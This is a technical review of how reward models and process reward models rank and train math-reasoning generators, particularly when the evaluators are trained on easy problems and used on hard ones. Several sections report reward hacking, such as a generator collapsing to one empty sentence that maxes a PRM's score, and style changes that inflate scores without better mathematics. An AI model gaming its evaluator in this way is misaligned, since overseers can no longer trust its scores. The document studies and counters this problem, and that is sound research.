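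Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Fixing the Broken Compass* that, for most of the MATH500 problems they examined, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples. They think reward models learn from a limited range of responses and misjudge unusual ones. The answer 56 in the kennel example was a rare wrong answer with a high score, which is why it won under best-of-n but lost the weighted vote.

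Li and colleagues sampled more varied solutions by raising the generator's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Best-of-n became steadily less accurate, while majority voting and pass@n (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) stayed roughly level except at high temperatures.

When the evaluator is poor, weighted voting can do better than best-of-n but still worse than majority voting, which ignores the evaluator. With 32 solutions per problem from Llama 3.1 8B, majority voting solved 57% of the MATH problems, weighted voting with an ORM 53%, and best-of-n with the same ORM 47%.

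### Results on harder competition problems

Sun and colleagues got their best ranking result, 52.5% on MATH500, with a 34-billion-parameter generator and 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting with the same generator reached 46.0% with 256 solutions, so the extra samples may account for some of the 6.5-point difference. The 34B evaluator also greatly improved the rankings of the 7B generator's solutions, and even the 7B evaluator helped the 34B generator.

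Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, with a larger advantage on the hard problems (levels 4 and 5). Sun and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators generalise from easy to hard better than generators do. But majority voting already gets most easy problems right, which leaves an evaluator fewer errors to correct. The evaluator could therefore produce a larger gain on hard problems even if it were less accurate on them.

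Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with publicly available reward models, whose training was not restricted to easy problems. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved at each difficulty level when these models ranked solutions generated by Qwen2.5-3B.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 93 | 80 | 76 | 61 | 37 |
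| Best-of-n, ORM | 86 | 72 | 73 | 62 | 38 |
| Best-of-n, PRM | 79 | 71 | 71 | 60 | 46 |

The PRM scored 14 points below voting on level 1 and 9 points above it on level 5. Easy-only training can't explain these reward models' better results on hard problems, so the pattern seems to come at least partly from ranking itself. Sun and colleagues do show, however, that evaluators trained on levels 1 to 3 can usefully rank solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5.

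The benefit also varied by subject. Sun and colleagues' evaluators generalised best in algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability. They don't give a reason. One possibility is that algebra errors often appear in a single line, such as a badly expanded bracket, while a wrong count often comes from missing a case or counting it twice. Each line of such a solution can be correct, so step checking tends to miss the error.

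### The missing comparison

Sun and colleagues describe evaluators that could be trained on either easy problems or all levels, but they report ranking results only for evaluators trained on easy problems. They compare these evaluators with majority voting, which shows that the evaluators help but not how much labels for hard problems would have added. Measuring that would require an evaluator trained on all levels to rank the same solutions.

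The supervision gap recovered, which Hase and colleagues used for generators, would work here with majority voting as the baseline:

(Easy evaluator − Voting) / (Full evaluator − Voting)

If voting solved 46% of problems and the easy-trained evaluator raised this to 52%, an evaluator trained on all levels might reach 54% or 64%. Easy labels would have recovered 75% of the possible gain in the first case and only 33% in the second. The published results can't distinguish between these cases.

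There is some reason to expect reward models to be less accurate on harder problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that process reward models (PRMs) trained on simpler datasets perform poorly on questions from harder ones. It also describes a mismatch that arises because different generators write their steps differently. An easy-to-hard test on a new generator's solutions combines the two problems, so it can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

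### Ranking programs

Sun and colleagues repeated the ranking experiment on the APPS programming problems, with an ORM trained only on the introductory tier. They used best-of-n because programs have no short final answer to vote on. The table shows strict accuracy for the 34B generator and evaluator, which is the percentage of problems for which the chosen program passed every test. The last row shows how often at least one of 16 programs passed.

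| Selection | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluator, one program | 21.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-4 | 24.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 30.0 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| Pass@16 | 44.0 | 18.3 | 8.0 |

The interview problems provide the best evidence of transfer. Best-of-16 raised the number solved from 18 to 32 out of 300. The 100 competition problems provide very little evidence, because the number solved rose only from one to three, and from none to three for the 7B models. On these problems, the average share of tests passed by the 34B model's chosen program was 10.5% with four samples and 10.0% with sixteen, so it did not improve steadily.

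The evaluator often chose an incorrect program when a correct one was available. Best-of-16 solved 68% of the introductory problems that a perfect selector would have solved, 58% of the interview problems and 38% of the competition problems. The share fell with difficulty, but the competition figure represents only three problems out of eight, and the shares for the 7B models were all close to half. Harder problems also tend to have fewer correct programs among the sixteen, so an equally accurate evaluator would choose a correct one less often.

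### The ceiling set by the generator

No ranking method can choose a correct solution that the generator hasn't written. If each sample has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n independent samples is correct is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample has a 5% chance of being correct, ten samples include a correct solution 40% of the time, and 100 samples do so 99% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, 100 samples include a correct solution only about 10% of the time. Pass@n is the probability that n samples include at least one correct solution, averaged over all problems.

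*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that pass@n kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. On a set of real software issues with automatic tests, the share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But where no automatic check was available, choosing answers by majority vote or with reward models stopped improving results after several hundred samples.

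The average success rate is a misleading guide to this ceiling because problems differ so much in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that Llama 3 8B solved MATH problems on an average of 27% of attempts. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that pass@n nearly reached 100% on level 1, while many level 5 problems never got a correct solution. Their 34B generator clearly outperformed the 7B one with a single sample, but the gap shrank as the number of samples increased to 1,024.

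Once a model has sampled enough solutions, finding a correct one becomes harder than generating one. Iyengar reports that pass@n for Llama 3 8B eventually reached 98%, while majority voting stayed near 43%. Even a good evaluator may not close the whole gap, because over thousands of attempts a model will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, and the evaluator should reject those solutions.

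### The ceiling set by the base rate

An evaluator with the same error rates on easy and hard problems would still be less trustworthy on the hard ones. If a share p of the samples is correct, and the evaluator accepts a share t of the correct solutions and f of the wrong ones, then tp of all samples are correct and accepted, while f(1 − p) are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are correct, called precision, is therefore:

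tp / [tp + f(1 − p)]

The table works this out for 1,000 samples.

| Samples that are right | Accepts right / wrong | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% / 10% | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| 5% | 90% / 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 5% | 80% / 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in the first two rows, but the second has far more wrong solutions for it to accept by mistake. In the third row, the evaluator is also less accurate on hard problems. Most of the further drop in precision comes from false positives, since accepting 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones would still give a precision of only 19%. To reach 90% precision when 5% of samples are right, an evaluator that accepts 90% of right solutions could accept only about 0.5% of wrong ones.

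More samples don't solve this problem. Iyengar derives the chance of returning a correct solution when the system picks at random among the accepted ones and counts as failing if it accepts none. If s is the share of all samples that the evaluator accepts, then for a single problem:

Success = precision × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, so precision limits the chance of success. In the second row of the table, s is 14%, so the chance of success is 4.5% with one sample, 25% with ten and 32% with thirty. At least one of the thirty samples is correct 79% of the time.

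Best-of-n can get past this limit because it uses the scores to choose among accepted solutions. Its accuracy is limited by the precision among the highest-scoring solutions, which may be higher or lower than the average for all accepted ones. Voting can do better by using agreement between solutions. The 45 right solutions in the second row all share an answer, so they win an unweighted vote among the accepted solutions unless more than 45 of the 95 wrong ones agree on another. But if the wrong solutions all make the same mistake, as many did in the hallway problem, their answer wins the vote.

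In practice, false-positive rates can be much higher than 10%. Iyengar analysed eight language models acting as judges on MATH500 and found that a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. If the rates stayed the same on problems where 5% of samples were right, precision would be 9%. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges barely helped, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Extra calls raise precision only if they increase the ratio t/f, which fell slightly here. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, and nine calls raised success by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

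Base rates also help explain two findings about computer programs that seem to conflict. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass, with 31% of GPT-4o's passing and 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time, the weak one is right 10% of the time, and every right program passes. With Iyengar's pass rates for wrong programs, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are then wrong, against 12% of the weak model's.

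A weak generator can't always match a stronger one by sampling more. If the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's accepted solutions are, choosing at random among those accepted solutions will never match the strong model's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o.

### When more samples stop helping

Extra samples can do harm only if returning a wrong answer is worse than returning none. Otherwise they are at worst wasted, since under Iyengar's formula success on a problem never falls as n grows. Stroebl and colleagues penalised wrong answers, giving a correct program a value of 1, no program 0 and a wrong program −c. Returning an accepted solution is then worthwhile only if precision is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c = 4. The evaluator's precision in the first row of the table is well above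 this threshold, but on the hard problems it would be better to return nothing.

With a penalty of 4, the optimal number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even when sampling itself carried no penalty. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly on hard ones, where programs that passed the tests were more often wrong. At lower penalties, some models benefited from many more attempts.

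Best-of-n can become less accurate with more samples even when wrong answers carry no extra penalty. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct solution and the highest-scoring wrong one. The group with the higher average score usually wins when there are few samples, but extreme scores decide the outcome when there are many, so the group with more widely spread scores can then win even if its average is lower.

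If right and wrong solutions have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates when μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c. The turning point is roughly:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Suppose the standard deviations differ by 0.3. If the means differ by 1, the turning point is about 259 samples, but if they differ by 0.7, it is about 15. A modest loss of accuracy on hard problems could therefore greatly reduce the number of samples worth drawing. The simple formula ignores how many samples are correct. When correct solutions are rare, there are fewer chances for one to get a very high score, so the turning point comes sooner.

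Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct solutions had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out, so the conditions for a decline were common. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point after which further selection by score brings no real gain. It likewise allows for cases where quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls before it rises.

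The number of samples at which best-of-n stops improving varies widely between experiments. Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 30 samples. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on MATH fell from 67% with 32 samples to 63% with 128. Accuracy with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier kept improving up to about 400 samples, and Lightman and colleagues' GPT-4-based PRM was still extending its lead at 1,860. Label quality matters too. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Training on easy problems should at least avoid that cause of decline, since people can label them reliably.

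### Choosing how many samples to draw

Iyengar proposes running a small pilot on problems with known answers, estimating how often the generator is right and how often the verifier is wrong, and using the formula to divide compute between sampling and checking. In each setting, a version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best available choice, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. But hard problems have no known answers to calibrate on. The generator is right much more often on easy problems, so a pilot on those would overestimate how often accepted solutions to hard problems are right.

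Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop sampling that doesn't need known answers. After at least 32 samples, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the correct solutions, and stops if the estimated turning point has passed. With the reward model most prone to decline, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation on the datasets where more samples did harm. It did not improve accuracy where more samples helped. The rule depends on correct solutions scoring higher on average, which might not hold when an evaluator is used on much harder problems.

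Agreement among the samples is another guide to a problem's difficulty. Li and colleagues compared three ways of estimating difficulty without knowing the correct answers, and the number of distinct final answers tracked it best. Their selection method stops early when the samples give few distinct answers. An easy-to-hard system could similarly keep the majority answer when nearly all samples agree and use evaluator-weighted voting when they don't. This rule fails when most samples share a mistake, so the evaluator should still check the leading answer if an error would be serious.

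## Reinforcement learning on hard problems without answers

Ranking leaves the generator unchanged, so every new problem requires dozens or hundreds of samples. Reinforcement learning instead uses the evaluator's scores to train the generator, so that its first answer is more likely to be right. The evaluator needs no answer key, so the generator can train on problems without known answers.

Sun and colleagues tried this with 7-billion-parameter generators and PRMs, both trained on levels 1 to 3. On easy questions, the reward could include a term that is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. On hard questions, the only reward was the PRM's score.

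### Three training algorithms

In repeated self-training, the generator writes 32 solutions to each question and a program discards those with wrong final answers. The generator then trains on up to 10 of the remaining solutions per question as worked examples, and the cycle repeats. Sun and colleagues stopped after two rounds because performance got worse from the third. They used only final-answer rewards here and did not use the evaluator.

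Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of solutions to the same question, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The iterative version samples new solutions and builds new pairs after each round, for up to five rounds. A solution's total is its PRM score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if its final answer is correct. Two solutions form a pair only if their totals differ by more than 1, which excludes pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong solution higher. In the kennel example, a correct solution with a PRM score of 0.8 has a total of 1.8, so it can form a pair with a wrong solution scored 0.1, but not with the false positive scored 0.9.

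Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the generator continually as it samples. A separate value model predicts the reward, and PPO makes solutions that beat the prediction more probable and the others less probable, in small steps. It also penalises the generator for moving away from its starting point. If π is the current generator and π₀ the original one, PPO maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

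The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved. Sun and colleagues set β to 0.01 for PRM800K and 0.002 for MetaMath. At 0.01, a solution that has become ten times as likely is penalised by only 0.023, which a slightly higher evaluator score can outweigh.

### Small gains on hard problems

With PRM800K data, PPO on all questions raised accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems and from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. With MetaMath data, PPO raised accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones. MATH500 has 238 easy and 262 hard problems, and the table converts these percentages to the number of problems each generator solved with a single answer.

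| Training | Reward | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 67 | 32 | 105 | 39 |
| Self-training, easy questions | Answers | 79 | 33 | 120 | 38 |
| DPO, easy questions | Answers and PRM | 100 | 32 | 128 | 42 |
| DPO, all questions | Easy answers and PRM | – | – | 118 | 28 |
| PPO, easy questions | Answers | 100 | 37 | 121 | 40 |
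| PPO, all questions | Easy answers and PRM | 108 | 39 | 128 | 42 |

PPO on all questions solved 41 more easy problems and 7 more hard ones with PRM800K, and 23 more easy problems and 3 more hard ones with MetaMath. The standard error of a score on the hard set is about 2.2 points, or six problems, so the gain of seven is slightly more than one standard error and the gain of three is about half of one. Because both generators attempted the same problems, the uncertainty also depends on how many results changed, but the paper gives only the totals. The gain of seven would be fairly convincing if PPO solved seven new problems and lost none, but it could easily be chance if PPO solved twenty and lost thirteen.

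Most of the small gain didn't come from the evaluator either. With PRM800K, PPO on easy questions with exact answers solved five more hard problems than fine-tuning alone. Adding the PRM and the hard questions raised the count by another two with both PRM800K and MetaMath. Iterative DPO reached the same MetaMath totals, 128 and 42, without training on any hard questions. No PPO run used the PRM on easy questions only, so the experiment can't separate the effect of step-by-step rewards from that of the hard questions.

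The paper's examples show both improvement and a change of style. In one problem, y varies inversely with √x, y is 15 when x is 24, and the task is to find x when y is 3. The fine-tuned generator made an algebra mistake and got 6.25, while the PPO-trained one got the correct answer, 600. Another problem asks for the surface area in square inches of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Both generators answered 6 without converting the units; the correct answer is 864. But the PPO-trained generator had switched to very short lines, most of them starting with "So". Sun and colleagues think this large shift helps explain why PPO worked so well with PRM800K, where the starting generator was weak. A change in presentation can make a model's reasoning more careful, but it can also raise a step evaluator's score without improving the mathematics.

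### A weak baseline for full supervision

Sun and colleagues report that supervision on easy problems beat supervision on all levels. Their best result was 34.0% on MATH500, compared with 31.4% from fine-tuning on every level and 31.2% from PPO with final answers at every level. It also beat the previous best reinforcement learning result, 33.0% from Wang and colleagues, but by only five problems out of 500.

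Beating full supervision means less here because full supervision reduced the number of hard problems solved. With PRM800K, PPO with true answers at every level lowered it from 32 to 28, a solve rate of 10.7%. With MetaMath, it fell from 39 to 35. Training only on hard questions and their answers was worse still, and the generator solved 24 hard problems after PPO and 21 after self-training. A 7B generator may solve these questions too rarely to learn much from them, as Yadav and colleagues suggested for their small models. Some of its right answers will also come from bad reasoning. The hard answers might have helped much more with a stronger generator or a better training recipe.

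The comparison also changed two things at once, because the PPO run with every answer didn't use the PRM. The closest comparison is iterative DPO on all questions with MetaMath, which used the PRM in both versions. Adding the true hard answers raised the number of hard problems solved from 28 to 32 and lowered the number of easy problems solved from 118 to 114, so the overall score stayed at 29.2%.

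Answers to hard problems also influenced the supposedly easy-only runs, because Sun and colleagues decided when to stop training using validation problems from all five difficulty levels. The generator never trained on those answers, but they could still help the researchers avoid keeping a version that had started to get worse on hard problems. This check would not be possible for hard problems whose answers are unknown.

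An easy-only validation set would remove the leak, but it could miss a drop in accuracy on hard problems. When iterative DPO trained on all questions with the PRM, the generator solved 13 more easy problems and 11 fewer hard ones, lowering hard accuracy from 14.9% to 10.7%. That loss is larger than any gain on hard problems in the study, and a researcher looking only at easy problems would have seen an improvement. The cause is unclear. Under the stated rule, a DPO pair requires a score gap of more than 1. A PRM score alone can't produce that gap, so the hard questions would have contributed no pairs. The different result suggests that another rule applied to them, but the paper doesn't describe one.

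### How a generator learns to exploit an evaluator

Reinforcement learning can turn an occasional evaluator mistake into a habit. GRPO, which samples a group of solutions and compares their rewards, shows how. It gives solution i the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a solution more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The evaluator scored the six kennel solutions 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The two correct solutions get advantages of 0.98 and 0.69, while the false positive, whose answer was 56, gets 1.27. An answer key would have given each correct solution 1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. The correct solutions won the weighted vote because their combined score was higher, but in training the false positive gets the strongest reinforcement, so the generator will write more solutions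 like it and the evaluator will reward those too.

A generator can exploit an evaluator without intending to, by producing output that the evaluator overrates. For example, *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a PRM that gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

The risk is greater on hard problems because correct solutions are rarer. If 5% of solutions are right, a group of 16 contains no right solution 44% of the time. With exact checks, every solution in that group gets a reward of 0, so the rewards don't change the generator. An evaluator still scores one of the wrong solutions highest. GRPO then divides the score differences by the group's standard deviation, so a group of wrong solutions scored between 0.01 and 0.03 can cause as large an update as a group with clear successes and failures.

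The evaluator is also likely to be less accurate on hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH500 but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low. Training the generator makes the scores less reliable, because its solutions gradually become less like those the evaluator learned from. Without answers to the hard problems, researchers cannot tell from a rising score whether the generator's mathematics is improving or it is exploiting the evaluator.

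### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect before researchers widely used PRMs as rewards. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses to general instructions, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a generator against one of the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

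The true score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the true score under reinforcement learning roughly followed:

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

Here a sets the initial improvement and b sets how quickly it fades. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero when d is about 7.4. Lowering b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a d of about 4.5. A modestly better evaluator therefore allows much more training before quality declines.

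In the experiments, the true score peaked higher with larger reward models. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger generators gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. The penalty slows the generator's movement away from that model, but someone still has to choose how far to let it move.

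DPO also has this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, which do not train a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues didn't split their tasks by difficulty. They trained the small reward models on the same kind of instructions that the generator later trained on, which is easier than moving from level 3 problems to level 5. An evaluator used on harder problems than it trained on has the errors they measured, plus any caused by the change in difficulty.

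### What happens when a PRM is the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator with GRPO on very hard problems from AIME 2024, using PRMs as the sole reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 3% to 4%, or about one problem out of 30.

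Rewording the trained generator's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, lowered their average score from the process reward model from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained generator averaged 0.246, so by this measure 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't be read as better problem solving either, because accuracy hardly changed during training.

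A larger PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, failed in a different way. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The generator had learned to output a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM checks for the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward, so a sentence with no mathematics scored well because it contained no mathematical mistake. Using the lowest score does prevent padding, since Shihab and Afrin (2026) show in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* that adding high-scoring steps can raise the mean but never the minimum. But it doesn't measure whether a solution makes progress towards an answer, a gap that Balcan and colleagues also acknowledged in their step-checking framework.

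The generator in this experiment could solve almost none of the problems, so exploiting the PRM was probably the only quick way to earn more reward. Agrawal and colleagues trained on MATH, where a generator could also earn more reward by solving more problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter generator scored 39.8% on MATH500 after training with exact checks but only 14.2% after training with the product of PRM step scores. Wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly tended to be longer and to repeat certain stylistic words. The gap was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter generator, which scored 61.0% with the PRM and 61.7% with exact checks.

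Learned rewards can also work well alone. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics reward model as the only source of reward. The generator's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 56.4%, close to the 58.3% reached by training with exact checks. The reward model wasn't trained only on easy problems, so this isn't an easy-to-hard result, but it shows that a generator doesn't always exploit a learned reward in a run of ordinary length.

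Agrawal and colleagues also tested the case closest to training without hard answers. They collected 2,969 MATH problems that their small generator failed on every attempt after a first round of training, then trained it on those alone. The generator scored 20.0% on MATH500 when trained with exact checks and 36.4% when trained with PRM scores. An evaluator can thus be useful where exact checks provide no signal. But the comparison doesn't include the generator's score before this training, so training with PRM scores may have improved the generator or only harmed it less than exact checks did. It's also unclear why PRM scores worked so much better here than on the full set of problems.

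A second evaluator can reveal exploitation without any answers. On those hard problems, solutions from the generator trained on PRM scores received an average score of 0.51 from the PRM used in training, but only 0.03 from a different PRM, Math-Shepherd. Solutions from a generator trained with Agrawal and colleagues' method, which was designed to resist exploitation, averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. The first generator's large gap suggests that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the PRM used to train it. But agreement between evaluators doesn't guarantee correctness, since both generators solved less than 2% of these problems.

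### The move to checkable answers

Since 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable answers has become the standard way to train reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an influential example. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, which the generator had to give in a specified format. For code, the program ran tests. A second, equally weighted reward encouraged the generator to mark its reasoning as separate from its answer. Training with GRPO on these rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

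DeepSeek deliberately avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such models can be exploited in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. An account of DeepSeek's early, unsuccessful attempt to use PRMs, summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), adds that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

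The company still used reward models for helpfulness and safety, which no program can check. But it used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because the model could learn to exploit them with longer use. This matches Gao and colleagues' finding that a learned reward is useful for only a limited amount of training.

These objections are weaker when the task is only to choose among sampled solutions, because ranking puts less optimisation pressure on the evaluator. They are strongest when exact answers are available, because those answers already provide a working signal and the evaluator adds risk. Sun and colleagues were interested in problems without such answers.

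### Combining exact checks with learned scores

On hard problems, exact checks give no training signal when every attempt fails. Agrawal and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter generator failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. After one pass of GRPO, it still failed every attempt on 39.9% and 78.2%, respectively.

They therefore used the PRM only when all the attempts at a problem were wrong, and exact checks otherwise. Adding this condition to the run that had scored 14.2% on MATH500 raised its score to 39.6%, about the same as with exact checks alone. Most of the damage had evidently come from letting PRM scores override reliable answers. Their full method, which also rewards each step according to the scores of the steps that follow it, reached 41.6%.

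Tao and colleagues, in work at Meta, use both signals on every problem. Their method, HERO, first separates solutions by whether an exact check accepts them, then uses the reward model to order solutions within each group. If s is a solution's reward-model score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its group, the reward is:

- −α + 2αs if the check rejects the solution
- (1 − β) + 2βs if the check accepts it

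With α and β both at 0.05, wrong solutions get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. In the kennel example, the false positive gets 0.05 despite its high score, and the two correct solutions get 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can't give a wrong solution a higher reward than a right one, but it can still distinguish among solutions when all of them are wrong. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

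After training on problems with easily checked answers, HERO averaged 62.0% on the four benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for exact checks alone and 56.4% for the reward model alone. The reward model's scores mattered more among answers marked wrong than among those marked right. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference, possibly because the exact check already prevented the most harmful mistakes.

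Both hybrids need a reference answer to every training problem, so neither can learn from an unsolved one.

### When a learned evaluator is still needed

An evaluator is useful when an answer exists but a program can't reliably match it. Tao and colleagues tested this with 250 problems whose answers can take many forms. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of right ones. At its most lenient setting, a reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. When they trained a generator on problems of this kind, its score on the four benchmarks fell from 48.2% to 47.4% with the rule-based check alone, but rose to 55.1% with the reward model alone and 56.8% with HERO. These answers are hard to check because of their form, and the problems themselves aren't necessarily difficult.

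The need for an evaluator is greater when nobody knows the answer. One alternative is to reward the generator for agreeing with its own majority answer or for being confident. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, point out that such rewards strengthen any mistake that many attempts share. In the hallway problem, the majority answer was 36, so rewarding agreement would have reinforced the unit error. The easy-trained evaluator's scores favoured the correct answer, 10, and could have trained the generator towards it. Majority rewards also need a short answer to vote on, so they can't be used for proofs.

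For unsolved questions, it makes sense to use the evaluator to rank solutions first, then to train the generator on its scores in short runs. Exact answers should still decide the reward on easy questions. A second evaluator, trained separately and never used as a reward, can score the generator's solutions to hard problems during training. If the first evaluator's scores keep rising while the second's level off or fall, the run should stop. People can also grade the updated generator's solutions to easy problems and retrain the evaluator on them. This would teach the evaluator to stop rewarding tricks that appear at every level of difficulty, but not those that work only on hard problems.

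## Testing whether the evaluator stays accurate as problems get harder

The last step is to check that the evaluator's scores still track correctness on hard problems. The easiest check is to count how often it picks a solution with the right answer, but an evaluator can do well on that count while missing many errors.

### Why good rankings can hide a poor evaluator

Ranking only compares solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't show whether an evaluator scores every solution to a hard problem too low. If the evaluator gives correct olympiad solutions 0.4 and incorrect ones 0.1, it ranks them perfectly, but a user who accepts only scores above 0.5 would reject every correct one. The result also depends on the generator. If its samples for a problem are all correct or all incorrect, every evaluator gets the same result on that problem.

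Two evaluators can guide a generator to nearly the same accuracy even when one is much better at finding errors. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared two PRMs trained on PRM800K, one built on Llemma and the other on Qwen2.5-Math. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator built its solutions step by step, with a PRM choosing among eight candidates. Averaged over six benchmarks, the generator solved 43.2% of problems with the Llemma PRM and 43.8% with the Qwen2.5-Math PRM, while majority voting over eight solutions reached 48.0%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether an evaluator can find errors, the two PRMs averaged 38.4 and 56.5 respectively.

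A fuller test measures how often the evaluator finds the first wrong step, how often it accepts a flawed solution at each level of difficulty, and whether its scores match how often solutions are actually correct. It also includes solutions from newer generators than the ones that produced the evaluator's training data.

### How ProcessBench works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH (1,000), and two sets that include olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). Half the solutions in each set reach the right final answer. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that it had no errors. An evaluator has to do the same.

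One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. The first error is the third step's claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which leads to 28 instead of 152. An evaluator that flags only the fourth step, which correctly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, gets no credit.

Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as wrong. The fourth step, for example, applies valid algebra to a wrong value. In their own benchmark, Pandit and colleagues instead count every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong.

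If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator names the exact first error, and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts, the score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

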